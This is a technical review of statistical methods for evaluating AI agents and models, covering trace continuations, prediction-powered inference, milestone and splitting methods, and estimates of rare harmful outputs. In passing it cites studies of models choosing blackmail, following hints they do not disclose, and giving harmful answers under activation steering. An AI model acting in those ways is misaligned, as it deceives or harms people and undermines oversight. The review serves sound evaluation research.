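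These positions are imprecise because the researchers used only 4 to 16 continuations at each point they tested. They counted a trace as recoverable as long as the measured success rate at that point or any later one was above 10%. If the true rate is 5%, there is a 34% chance of at least one success in eight continuations, which is enough to pass that threshold. These chance successes make the point of no return look later than it is.

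In other traces, the chance of success falls more gradually. Wang and colleagues continued failed traces from three successive positions and found average success rates of 40%, 26% and 13%. Even at the last position, 36% of the groups of continuations included both successes and failures. Macar and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint that the model followed but did not mention. They copied increasingly long portions of the model's reasoning into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations at each point. The model's tendency to give the hinted answer usually rose gradually over the trace, without a single decisive sentence.

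*Thought Anchors* (2025) finds that sentences that make a plan or deal with uncertainty shift the distribution of answers more than sentences that calculate or recall facts. In the blackmail scenarios, Macar and colleagues found that planning sentences had a relatively large effect on the decision when the researchers also removed the sentence's content from the rest of the reasoning. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect. A plan is therefore a natural place to look for a change in the probability of success, though plans can come early in a trace, where restarting saves little.

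At the other extreme, the outcome can depend on a single symbol near the end. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) continues a model's successful reasoning from just before and just after the first arithmetic operator in its answer. Continuations succeed 61.7% of the time from before the operator and 99.9% of the time from after it.

The first appearance of a correct answer is a less reliable guide. *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (2026) finds that a correct answer often first appears well before the end of a trace. In one example, the model reaches the answer after 500 tokens and writes another 452. But a model can later abandon a correct answer, and early stopping reduces accuracy in *VERS*, which shows that later reasoning can correct a wrong answer.

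Most of these studies select traces by their outcome or by some other feature, so they do not provide the V_b used in the cost formula. An evaluator can estimate it from a pilot that runs several continuations from each of a random sample of partial traces. The variance of the per-trace averages overestimates V_b because it also includes V_w/m. With V_b = 0.05, V_w = 0.1936 and four continuations per trace, it would be about 0.098, nearly twice V_b. To correct for this, the evaluator can estimate V_w from the disagreement among continuations of the same partial trace and subtract V_w/m from the variance of the averages.

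### Access, restarts and standard errors

Developers of closed models often withhold token probabilities or provide only the highest few. Many also hide the raw reasoning or don't let users restart a model partway through it. With open-weight models, an evaluator can read the probabilities and restart the reasoning, but the restart has to reproduce the original tokens because the same text can split into tokens in different ways, which changes the probabilities of later tokens. When Zhou and colleagues append an answer, they avoid this problem by ending the reasoning one character before the answer marker is complete, since that last character can combine differently with the text after it.

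To restart an agent, the evaluator must also restore its environment. Wang and colleagues ran agents in simple puzzle worlds, where the instructions, past actions and observations were enough to resume from any point. But a coding agent may have changed files, installed packages and left programs running. The evaluator can restore these from a snapshot of the whole virtual machine, but can't restore a live website or reproduce another person's replies. If the restored environment differs from the original in a way that affects success, the continuations estimate the wrong probability.

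Restarts also use compute. In the example where the partial trace takes 9 units and each continuation takes 1, suppose that restoring the environment and rereading the partial trace takes 1 extra unit for every continuation after the first. The best number of continuations then falls from six to four, and the saving falls from 49% to 35%.

Continuations of the same partial trace are not independent runs. Emadi (2026) notes in *The Critical Horizon* that if the outcomes of parallel runs have a correlation of ρ, even an unlimited number of them is equivalent to only 1/ρ independent runs. For continuations, ρ is V_b/(V_b + V_w). The limit is therefore 1.6 independent runs per partial trace in the two-plan example and 4.9 in the example where the outcome is decided late.

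In that second example, an evaluator with 100 partial traces and six continuations of each might treat the results as 600 independent runs and report a standard error of 2.0 percentage points, when the true standard error is 2.9 points. The evaluator should instead average the six outcomes for each partial trace and compute the standard error from the 100 averages. If several partial traces come from the same item and the target is a wider population of items, the evaluator should average within each item first, as in Miller's method for groups of related questions.

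## Predicting outcomes from traces and correcting the prediction errors

To generate continuations, the evaluator must be able to restart the system. With only recorded traces, they must instead learn how traces relate to outcomes. They can fit a regression to features of earlier traces, or ask a language model to read each trace and estimate the probability of success. Either method gives a prediction f, which will differ somewhat from the true conditional expectation.

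### The bias of a plug-in estimate

A plug-in estimate replaces observed outcomes with predicted ones. In the two-plan example, the agent chooses the good plan 40% of the time. If a predictor correctly gives the good plan a 0.9 chance of success but gives the bad plan 0.2 instead of 0.1, its predictions average 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, while the true success rate is 0.42.

A prediction has a variance of 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.7² = 0.1176, less than half the 0.2436 of an outcome. Over n runs, the mean squared errors are

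plug-in: 0.1176/n + 0.06²

counting successes: 0.2436/n

The two estimates have equal error at n = 35. With 10 runs, the plug-in estimate's error is 37% lower than the other's. With 500 runs, it is about eight times as high, because its bias doesn't shrink with more runs. The predictor ranks the two plans correctly, so a test of its ranking ability would not reveal this bias.

*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses plug-in predictions to shorten agent evaluations. It trains two classifiers on other agents' traces from the same benchmark, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. If either classifier becomes confident enough during a run, *EarlyEval* stops the run and records the predicted outcome. On SWE-bench Verified, this eliminated 26% of the agents' steps, and 95% of the predictions were correct. It changed an agent's measured success rate by 1.1 percentage points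 on average.

The success classifier was unreliable on TerminalBench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, so Shi and colleagues ranked agents there using only the failure classifier. Its mistakes can only turn successes into failures. In one setting, it stopped 19.3% of runs, of which 10.6% would have succeeded. The average success rate should therefore fall by 0.193 × 0.106, or 2.0 percentage points, which matches the shift they report. One agent lost 4.6 points. The rankings changed little because most agents' scores shifted in the same direction, but running the benchmark more times would not correct the lower scores.

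### Adding the average error

The evaluator can remove the bias by grading some runs. Suppose they have N ungraded traces and n graded runs, chosen at random from the same system and items. Write Y for an outcome. The corrected estimate is

average of f over the ungraded traces + average of (Y − f) over the graded runs

For any predictor fixed in advance, the corrected estimate has expected value E[f] + E[Y] − E[f] = E[Y]. In the example, the second average has an expected value of −0.06, which corrects 0.48 to 0.42.

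The two averages come from separate runs, so their variances add:

0.1176/N + 0.0924/n

The second figure is the variance of the prediction error. Within each plan, the outcome has a variance of 0.09. The average error also differs between the plans, 0 for the good one and −0.1 for the bad one, which adds 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.0024. As the number of ungraded traces grows, the variance of the estimate approaches 0.0924/n, compared with 0.2436/n for counting successes among the graded runs. A perfect predictor would reach 0.09/n, so the mistake about the bad plan now adds only 0.0024/n.

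A bad enough predictor still makes the estimate noisier. A predictor that mixed up the plans, giving 0.1 to the good one and 0.9 to the bad one, would leave the estimate unbiased but raise its variance to at least 0.70/n, nearly three times that of counting.

The predictor can also be a judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts. For this case, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that the corrected estimate is unbiased at any sample size and derives its exact variance. If a judge mislabels one in ten successes and one in ten failures, its verdicts on this agent average 0.436. The corrected estimate averages 0.42, and its variance tends to 0.0997/n.

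The same correction would work for early stopping. Out of 1,000 TerminalBench runs, the failure classifier would stop about 193, of which about 20 would have succeeded. The evaluator could let a randomly chosen fifth of the 193 run to the end and count each success as five. This would remove the 2-point bias, but it would add a standard error of about 0.9 points and reduce the saving in steps by a fifth.

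The evaluator has to choose which runs to grade randomly, or at least with known probabilities. An evaluator who graded only runs with the good plan would find an average error of zero and leave the estimate at 0.48.

### When ungraded traces are worth having

If the evaluator grades every trace, the predictions in the two averages cancel, leaving only the plain success fraction. A predictor is therefore useful only for traces without outcomes, and these traces are worth collecting only if they require far fewer resources than graded runs.

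Suppose a trace costs 1 unit and grading it costs g more. The evaluator can average the predictions over all N traces, including the n graded ones. In the example, the variance is then 0.1512/N + 0.0924/n, and for a fixed budget the best share of traces to grade is √(0.0924/(0.1512g)). This share reaches 100% at g = 0.61, so the evaluator should grade every trace if g is below 0.61.

| Cost of grading, relative to a trace | Best share to grade | Variance, relative to grading every trace |
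|---|---|---|
| 0.61 or less | 100% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 78% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 25% | 0.68 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.48 |

The correction has no use for complete runs with automatic scoring. Unit tests, for example, take almost no compute compared with hours of work by a coding agent. The correction helps when an expert must read a long proof or research report to grade it. It can also help when the evaluator stops some runs partway, because getting the outcome of a stopped run would also require finishing it.

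### Keeping the predictor separate from the runs it corrects

The proof that the correction is unbiased requires a predictor that doesn't depend on the graded runs. Suppose a flexible model memorises the outcomes of the graded runs and predicts 0.5 for any trace it has not seen. Its errors on the graded runs are all zero, so the predictor wrongly appears perfect, the correction is zero, and the estimate tends to 0.5.

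Cross-fitting avoids this without setting aside a separate training set. The evaluator splits the graded runs into, say, five groups, and for each group fits a predictor on the other four. They use that predictor to score the ungraded traces and to measure the errors on the group left out, then average the five corrected estimates. The memorising model would predict 0.5 for every run in the left-out group, and its average error of −0.08 would correct the estimate to 0.42. Runs of the same item should stay in the same group, since a model can memorise items as well as runs.

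### Control variates and human grading

The corrected estimate is an example of a control variate, a correlated quantity with a known or cheaply estimated mean that is used to subtract noise. When the predictions on the graded runs are higher than usual, those runs were probably easier or luckier than usual, so the evaluator lowers the estimate:

average outcome − α × (average f on the graded runs − average f on all traces)

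With α = 1, this is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. The best coefficient is α = Cov(Y, f)/Var(f). In the two-plan example it is 8/7, which scales the predicted gap between the plans from 0.7 to the true 0.8 and lowers the limiting variance to 0.09/n. For the predictor that swaps the plans, it is −1, which gives the same limiting variance. For a predictor unrelated to the outcome, it is 0, so the estimate is the plain success fraction.

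With unlimited ungraded traces, the best coefficient reduces the variance by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes. An evaluator can therefore estimate the reduction from a small pilot. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (Zhou, Song and Zanette, 2025) uses this method to reduce the number of human judgments needed to compare chatbots. People choose the better of two responses for a sample of prompts, while a language model, or a smaller reward model trained to score responses, chooses for every prompt.

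The savings in human judgments were modest. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 human preferences, GPT-4 and an off-the-shelf reward model with 8 billion parameters each reduced the number needed by 12.2% on average. Another reward model, Skywork-8B, reduced it by 8.3%, and by 24.8% after Zhou and colleagues trained it on human judgments of other chatbots. On a second collection, MT Bench, the largest reduction was 12.6%. GPT-4 and the newly trained reward model both gave win rates with large errors when used alone, but they still helped as control variates.

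A stronger judge may not save much more. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) finds that GPT-5.2 agrees with people on 68% of Arena comparisons. If people and the judge each chose both sides equally often, that would imply a correlation of 0.37 and a saving of about 13%. People's preferences are partly a matter of taste, which no judge can predict from the responses. Correlations could be higher when the outcome being predicted is a test of whether a patch works.

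Zhou and colleagues estimate α from the same human judgments that it corrects, which introduces a small bias. They resampled each comparison 1,000 times and found that the bias was negligible and the observed savings matched ρ² almost exactly. But they were estimating the average human preference over a fixed collection of prompts, for which the judge's average is known exactly. The variance of an estimated win rate over all possible prompts is proportional to (1 − ρ²)/k + ρ²/n, where k is the number of prompts with human judgments and n is the total number. With n = 4k, the 24.8% reduction in variance becomes 18.6%, and with n = k there is no reduction.

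### Recognising hard tasks and recognising bad runs

Many predictors of agent success look accurate because they identify hard tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two coding tasks. An agent solved one task in nine out of ten runs and the other in one out of ten. A predictor that gives every run its task's failure rate ranks a random failure as riskier than a random success 90% of the time, counting ties as half. This figure, called the AUROC, is 50% within either task, the same as guessing.

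Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested predictors of failure on 80,036 traces from three Llama-3 models. A predictor that knew only how often each model failed each task had an AUROC of 0.945. One that read the first five turns of the trace had an AUROC of 0.686 overall, but only 0.543 among runs of the same model on the same task. This same-model, same-task AUROC rose to 0.653 after 20 turns. In another 67,074 traces from a larger coding model, it stayed at chance level for all 20 turns.

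For a fixed set of items, a predictor can reduce the noise only by distinguishing successful from failed runs of the same item. On an item that the system solves half the time, an AUROC of 0.65 corresponds to a yes-or-no predictor that is right 65% of the time. Its correlation with the outcome is 0.3, so even with unlimited ungraded traces it would remove only 9% of the variance. If the goal is to estimate performance on a wider population of tasks, recognising hard tasks also helps, because ungraded tasks then provide information about the mix of difficulties. But a predictor could do much of this from the task descriptions, without any runs.

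Other results are mixed. *Divergent Paths* (2026) trains a separate classifier for each task and finds that it can distinguish successful from failed runs on three benchmarks. The traces therefore contain information about individual runs, but fitting such classifiers requires graded runs of each task. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests how well models make programs faster, compares three runs of each model on each task and finds no clear relationship between the final score and any of four trace features chosen in advance. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) finds, in a test with six models, that trace features can make predictions worse for a model left out of the training data.

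### Using a model's judgments of other models' work

In *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a different control variate. A model that can't solve a maths problem may still recognise the better of two solutions, so they ask it to compare solutions by other models and use its choices to reduce the noise in its accuracy score.

The motivation given for the method is the spread in published scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The scores range from 40.2% to 65.2%. Chance variation between runs has a standard deviation of at most 3.6 points on a set this size, so most of the gap must come from differences in prompts, settings or scoring, which a better estimator would not remove.

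For each question x, the target model gives one answer, with outcome Y. Auxiliary models write two solutions, and the target model chooses between them. Call the two solutions and the choice z. Now define

τ(x, z) = probability of a correct answer, given the question and z

m(x) = average of τ(x, z) over all the z that could have arisen for that question

The score for the question is

Y − τ(x, z₁) + m(x)

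where z₁ is the first comparison. Dong and colleagues approximate m(x) by averaging over ten further comparisons with fresh solutions. They call the average score over all questions the one-step estimator, because it makes a single correction to plain accuracy. In their experiments, Gemini 3 Flash estimates τ by reading the question, the two solutions and the target model's choice. Training a predictor on the few available questions would have been impractical.

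If τ is exact, the correction reduces the variance of a question's score by

E[Var(τ(x, z) | x)]

Dong and colleagues also prove that no regular estimator has lower variance in large samples when the distribution of comparisons for each question is known. The variation in difficulty between questions remains because m(x) is part of the score.

### Results on GPQA, AIME and GSM8K

The experiments covered ten target models and three benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the 30 competition problems of AIME 2025, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 school maths problems. For each benchmark, Dong and colleagues took a subset of the questions and compared both estimates with plain accuracy on the full benchmark. GPT-5 mini wrote both auxiliary solutions in one set-up, and DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote one of them in the other. The table gives the average absolute error over the ten models, in percentage points, calculated from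 the published scores.

| Benchmark | Questions used | Plain accuracy | One-step, GPT-5 mini only | One-step, both auxiliary models | Estimates that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 50 of 198 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 20 of 20 |
| AIME 2025 | 15 of 30 | 5.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 16 of 20 |
| GSM8K | 100 of 1,319 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 17 of 20 |

For example, Llama-3.3-70B's plain accuracy on the GPQA subset was 32.0%, compared with 47.0% on the full benchmark. The one-step estimates were 37.6% and 37.2%.

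The four AIME estimates that got worse were for Qwen3-Next-80B and Llama-3.3-70B. Their plain accuracy on the subset already equalled the full score, so any correction had to make the estimate worse. The largest resulting error was 5.3 points. On GSM8K, with both auxiliary models, the estimates for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-Next-80B got worse by 0.3 points and one other did not change. The published table lists gains of 0.24 and 0.50 points for Qwen3-Next and the unchanged model, but these do not match the scores beside them. Dong and colleagues note that the theory guarantees lower variance on average, not a smaller error every time.

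### Whether the comparison is informative

There is a gain only if the comparison helps predict which answers are correct among repeated attempts at the same question. Dong and colleagues argue that this condition holds naturally because the target model produces both the answer and the comparison.

A trace doesn't reduce noise in the outcome of a separate call, even when the same model makes both calls. Suppose a model solves a question half the time and picks the better of two solutions 80% of the time. If it answers and chooses in separate calls, a good choice doesn't make a correct answer any more likely on that attempt. The model may well choose better on questions it usually solves, but m(x) already accounts for that difference between questions. Given the question, the two calls are independent, so τ(x, z) equals m(x) and the gain is zero.

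The calls appear to be separate, because the published comparison prompt contains the question and the two auxiliary solutions but not the target model's own answer. In the simulations, by contrast, Dong and colleagues created the dependence by adding part of the target model's random error to the auxiliary answers and setting the preference according to which auxiliary answer was closer to the target model's own. The large gains in the simulations show that the method works when this dependence exists.

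The Rao-Blackwell theorem gives a stronger argument. Each question has eleven comparisons. The one-step estimator takes Y, subtracts the prediction made from the first comparison, and adds the average of the predictions made from the other ten. If all eleven arose in the same way, it makes no difference which one comes first. Averaging the estimate over all eleven choices of the first comparison cancels the correction and leaves Y. Plain accuracy is therefore the conditional expectation of the one-step estimate given the data without the order of the comparisons, so it can't have a higher variance. This holds for any fixed predictor, however good. The one-step estimator can have a lower variance only if the first comparison is related to the answer in a way that the other ten are not.

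The results on the full benchmarks show how much noise the correction can add. On all 30 AIME questions, it moved scores by an average of 2.8 points. QwQ-32B-Preview solved 30.0% of the questions, but its corrected score was 24.6% in one set-up and 35.2% in the other. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash both solved 96.7%, and the method ranks GPT-5.2 higher in both set-ups. Dong and colleagues suggest that it can therefore separate the two models, but on the subset of 15 questions it ranks Gemini 3 Flash higher in both set-ups.

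### What else could explain the improvement

The main results use one subset per benchmark, and all ten models answer the same questions, so the ten improvements are not independent. On the AIME subset, plain accuracy was too low for seven models and too high for only one, so any tendency to raise scores would have looked like an improvement for most models.

But that cannot be the whole explanation, because pure noise would rarely improve estimates so consistently. On GPQA, six models scored too high on the subset and four too low, and every correction went in the right direction. Dong and colleagues also tested five models on a second AIME subset of 15 questions and on another of 25, and all ten estimates improved, some by going up and others by going down. On the original AIME subset, corrections made with different auxiliary models or a different comparison prompt also improved the estimates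 for all five models tested.

The improvements are also larger than one would expect from the theory. The mean squared error over the ten models fell by about 70% on GPQA, and by 86% on GSM8K with GPT-5 mini alone. If success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 1, removing all the luck from individual answers would reduce the variance by only two thirds. The measured percentages are imprecise because they come from a single subset.

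Another experiment compares the method with asking each question repeatedly. On GPQA, Dong and colleagues had five models answer each question 12 times, to match the budget of one answer and 11 comparisons. For four of the five models, the one-step estimate was closer to the full-benchmark score than the average of the 12 answers was. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the 12 answers averaged 76.8% accuracy, and the full-benchmark score was 82.8%. If these were the same 50 questions, as an equal-budget comparison requires, they were harder for Claude than the rest. An unbiased correction for luck in the answers should then give about 77% on average, but the one-step estimates were 80.6% and 81.4%. These are closer to the full-benchmark score, but the method uses no data that could show the other 148 questions are easier.

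One possibility is that the experiments differed from the published description. For example, the first comparison may have taken place in the same conversation as the answer, which would create the required dependence. Alternatively, predictions for the rest of the benchmark may have entered the average, which would turn the method into ordinary prediction-powered inference across questions and pull the estimates towards the full score. A third possibility is selection, since Dong and colleagues chose a prompt without worked examples after finding that it gave more reliable predictions. The published results do not distinguish between these explanations.

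They do suggest that the first comparison was unusual. On all 198 GPQA questions, 19 of the 20 corrected scores are lower than plain accuracy, and the average drop across all 20 is 1.2 points. An unbiased correction should raise scores about as often as it lowers them. But if the models judged the same auxiliary solutions, one unusual set could have shifted many scores together.

Dong and colleagues have released their code, so other researchers could rerun the analysis with a different one of the eleven comparisons placed first. If the improvement disappears, the original first comparison was somehow linked to the answer. They could also repeat the experiment on several hundred random subsets to measure the variance directly.

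A predictor that used the target model's reasoning would more clearly meet the condition, because the reasoning and the answer come from the same run. The evaluator would estimate m(x) by averaging predictions over more traces for the same question. On these benchmarks, however, a program can check each answer with very little computation, so the evaluator could grade the extra traces instead of predicting their outcomes.

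## Rare successes, rare harms and the milestone method

When a system succeeds about half the time, using traces can reduce the number of runs an evaluator needs by perhaps two thirds. The reduction can be far larger for rare events. Safety evaluations often concern such events, for example a cyberattack that an agent seldom completes or a harmful answer that a model gives once in 10,000 attempts.

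An evaluator who sees no such event in 1,000 runs has learned little about how rare it is. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 3/n. So zero events in 1,000 runs is consistent with any rate up to about 0.3%, which is 30 times as high as 1 in 10,000.

Such rates matter for widely used models. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that a model that answers a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, produces about one harmful output a day. They sent 313 harmful requests to five open-weight models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. However,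 an automatic judge decided which answers were harmful. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless.

### Multiplying the chances of each step

In 2024, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed the milestone method for tasks that an agent almost never completes. The evaluator divides the task into ordered steps, estimates the chance of completing each step given the previous ones, and multiplies:

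P(success) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each one time in 20, so it solves the task one time in 400. In 100 full runs, there is a 78% chance of no successes, and only about five runs get past the first milestone. With the milestone method, the evaluator makes 100 attempts at the first milestone and 100 at the second, each of the latter starting from a point where the first is complete. This uses the same compute as 100 full runs if each milestone takes half a run. The standard error falls from 0.50 to 0.16 percentage points, and the chance of an estimate of zero falls to about 1%.

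The restarts are essential because if the evaluator took both rates from the same 100 full runs, their product would equal the plain success fraction, as in the two-plan example.

### A test on ten tasks

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, by Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), was the first close analysis of the milestone method. They tested agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 on ten tasks, such as debugging a program and then using its output in a calculation. Each task had two to eight milestones. They ran every task 100 times from start to finish and also took 100 samples per milestone. For milestones after the first, each sample started from a random trace in which the agent itself had passed the previous milestone.

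When a full run counted as a success only if it submitted the right answer to every milestone in order, the observed success rate fell within the milestone method's 97.5% confidence interval on nine of the ten tasks. When only the final answer counted, the rate was above the interval on seven tasks and within it on the other three. The table shows six of the ten tasks.

| Task | Milestone estimate | Full runs, every milestone in order | Full runs, final answer only |
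|---|---|---|---|
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 39.2% | 46% | 79% |
| Freon volume | 55.6% | 58% | 91% |
| Food sales | 76.9% | 73% | 95% |
| Collatz sequence | 66.6% | 72% | 76% |
| Fibonacci square | 24.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Modifying a script | 0.1% | 1% | 3% |

Two of the seven misses are marginal. On the Collatz task, the observed rate was less than one percentage point above the interval, and a rate from 100 runs has a standard error of about four points. But chance can't explain the large gaps between the two gradings, because both used the same runs. On the freon task, 33 of the 100 runs reached the right answer without submitting every milestone correctly in order. Agents sometimes guessed the result of a step or used an unexpected method. In one calculation, the agent measured speed in marathons per hour instead of kilometres per hour.

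Nine of the ten tasks had final-answer success rates of at least 25%, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about rare successes. The tenth task, modifying a script, had three successes in 100 runs. If its true success rate was 3%, the estimate was 30 times too low.

### Unlisted routes and borrowed solutions

Suppose an agent solves a task by the listed route in 2% of runs and by an unlisted route in another 3%, so its true success rate is 5%. On the listed route, it passes the first milestone 10% of the time and then the second 20% of the time. With 1,000 samples per milestone, the milestone estimate averages 2%, with a standard error of 0.23 percentage points. More samples would reduce the standard error, but the estimate would still average 3 percentage points too low. Counting successes in full runs gives a lower mean squared error if the evaluator does about 50 runs or more.

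Højmark and colleagues prove that the milestone estimate has no more variance than the plain success fraction from the same number of full runs. But the proof assumes that the success rate equals the product of the milestone rates, which is false when an agent can succeed without reaching every milestone.

A second bias comes from the starting points. Phuong and colleagues began each stage from a person's solution to the previous stages, so they measured how often the agent can continue a person's work. That work may be tidier than the agent's own, or it may use tools the agent handles badly. On the script task, only seven of the 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and their solutions were poor. When the researchers restarted the second milestone from a human solution instead, the estimate rose from 0.1% to 4.3%. This is closer to the observed 3%, but only because one bias offset the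 other.

If the agent can't pass a milestone, Phuong and colleagues use expert best-of-N. The model writes N possible next messages, the evaluator sorts them from most to least probable, and a human expert picks the first one that would make progress. Picking the message in position i multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)).

This resembles importance sampling, which draws samples from a distribution q that produces the event more often than the true distribution p and weights each sample by p/q. But 1/(i(i + 1)) is not p/q. At a step where nearly every message would make progress, the weight should be close to 1, but the largest possible weight, given to the first position, is 1/2. Højmark and colleagues included an easy eight-step task in which the agent keeps doubling a number. The agent solved it 96% of the time, but the expert method estimated 0.4%, the product of eight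 factors of 1/2. The method underestimated the final-answer rate on all ten tasks, even though the researchers left failed attempts out of the average.

### Splitting runs at each level

Rare-event simulation has an older method that restarts the system only from its own partial traces. Kahn and Harris described it in 1951 for particles passing through nuclear shielding, and researchers have since rediscovered it many times. Hodgson, Johansen and Pollock (2021), in *Unbiased Simulation of Rare Events in Continuous Time*, describe a version called fixed-effort splitting. For an AI agent, it would work as follows:

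1. Choose a sequence of levels, such as milestones, ending with the event itself.
2. Start N runs and save the state of each run when it first reaches level 1. Record the fraction that reach it.
3. Draw N restart points at random from the saved states, allowing repeats. Continue each with fresh randomness until it reaches the next level or ends, and record the fraction that reach that level.
4. Repeat step 3 up to the last level and multiply the fractions. If no run reaches some level, the estimate is zero.

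The milestone method extends the continuation of ordinary runs from a single restart point to several in a row. Lagnoux and Lezaud (2016), in *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities*, give a short proof that a simpler version is unbiased. In this version, each run that reaches a level splits into R copies. Each copy behaves as the original would have, so each split multiplies the expected number of runs that reach any later state by R. Dividing the final count by N, and by R once for each level where runs split, therefore gives an unbiased estimate.

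The conditions for ordinary continuations also apply to splitting. The evaluator must restore everything that affects the rest of the run, including the remaining budget, and must choose restart points from the system's own runs without favouring the more promising ones. Splitting also requires every route to the event to pass through every level. Højmark and colleagues' version of the milestone method was nearly identical to fixed-effort splitting but did not meet this last condition.

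Evaluators can drop that condition if they let every run finish and weight the results. In the two-route example, suppose the evaluator starts 1,000 runs, and about 100 reach the first milestone. The evaluator splits each of these into ten copies, and each copy counts as a tenth of a run. On average, 200 of the 1,000 copies succeed, which counts as 20 successes. Another 30 runs succeed by the unlisted route, and each counts as one full success. The estimate therefore averages 50/1,000, or 5%, which is the true success rate.

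But in this case, removing the bias also removes the benefit. If the second milestone takes half a run, the 900 extra copies take as much compute as 450 full runs. They reduce the variance by about 30%, about the same as 450 more ordinary runs would. Most successes come by a route on which the evaluator makes no copies, so their contribution is as noisy as before.

*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, by Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), extends the idea to levels chosen during the simulation. The algorithm ranks runs by the highest progress score each has reached, then repeatedly retires the lowest-ranked runs and replaces them with branches of the others. Retired runs keep their weights, so their results can still count towards the estimate. Bréhier and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any progress score, provided the program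 handles ties correctly. Ties would be common if an agent's score were just the number of milestones it had passed.

### How much splitting can save

With plain sampling, the standard error as a fraction of the true rate p is about 1/√(np) for n runs, as Hodgson and colleagues note. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a million, and an evaluator can find six levels on the way to it, where a run has a one in ten chance of passing each level it reaches. With 1,000 continuations per level, splitting gives a relative standard error of about 23%. If the levels are equally long, this takes as much compute as 1,000 full runs. Plain sampling would need about 18 million full runs to reach the same relative error.

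This calculation assumes that all the runs at a level have the same chance of going further. The ideal progress score is therefore the probability that the event will happen, given the trace so far. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* why this score is hard to obtain for language models. Before the first token, it equals the probability that the evaluator wants to estimate. Computing it exactly means summing over all continuations, and even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, has about 10⁴⁷ possible outputs of just ten tokens. Training a model to predict the score requires examples of the event, which are rare by definition.

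A poor progress score doesn't bias the estimate, but it can make most estimates too low. Suppose half of the true probability comes from a route that splitting finds in only one repetition out of 100. The other 99 repetitions give about half the true probability, and the one that finds the route gives about 50 times the true probability. The average is right, but an evaluator who runs the procedure once will almost certainly get an underestimate. Bréhier and colleagues call this problem "apparent bias". In their experiments, different progress scores sometimes gave confidence intervals that didn't overlap because there were too few repetitions. They suggest comparing several scores, since the estimates should agree with enough repetitions.

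### Rare outputs of language models

Much of the recent work on rare outputs uses importance sampling with correct weights. Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed request by sampling from an altered version of the model. They shift its internal activations towards harmful answers, and mix in the original model so that every answer the original could give remains possible. Both versions provide token probabilities, so the researchers can calculate the weight p/q exactly.

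In the ideal case, the altered model gives the same harmful answers 1,000 times as often. If the original rate is 1 in 10,000, then 500 samples contain about 50 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and the estimate has a relative error of about 13%. With the original model, 500 samples would have only a 5% chance of including any harmful answers. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match estimates from plain sampling. Their reference rates came from 10,000 samples per request, which is too few to confirm the method's accuracy for rates much below 1 in 10,000. They also found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request could change the rate by several orders of magnitude.

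Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events, with reference probabilities as low as one in a billion. They trained a copy of the model to produce the event more often, while limiting how far it moved from the original. For one family of events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷, their method was over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. The estimates were still rough: with 128 samples each on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16.

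For long agent traces, the weights can vary too widely to give a reliable estimate. The environment's responses cancel from p/q if they follow the same rules under both models, but the ratio is still a product over every token the model writes. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. Over 10,000 tokens, the standard deviation of the total is 5, so a typical weight can be off by a factor of about 150, and a few samples would dominate the estimate. An altered model can also miss some of the ways the original causes harm, which usually leads to an underestimate, just as an unlisted route does.

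Other researchers vary the prompt instead of the model's random choices. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, by Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), uses subset simulation, a method from structural engineering related to splitting. It makes small random changes to the inputs that produced the most extreme results, and keeps a change only if the new result stays above the current level. With as few as 200 evaluations, the researchers estimated how often prompts make a model write extremely long responses. Length is easy to use as a progress score because a long response is partway to a longer one. Deception is harder to score this way because it is less clear what a partly deceptive answer would be. The prompts also come from an artificial distribution, and the researchers warn against reading the results as rates in real use. *SCARCE* (2026) applies related ideas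 to failures across a fleet of language models.

### Partial progress and capped runs

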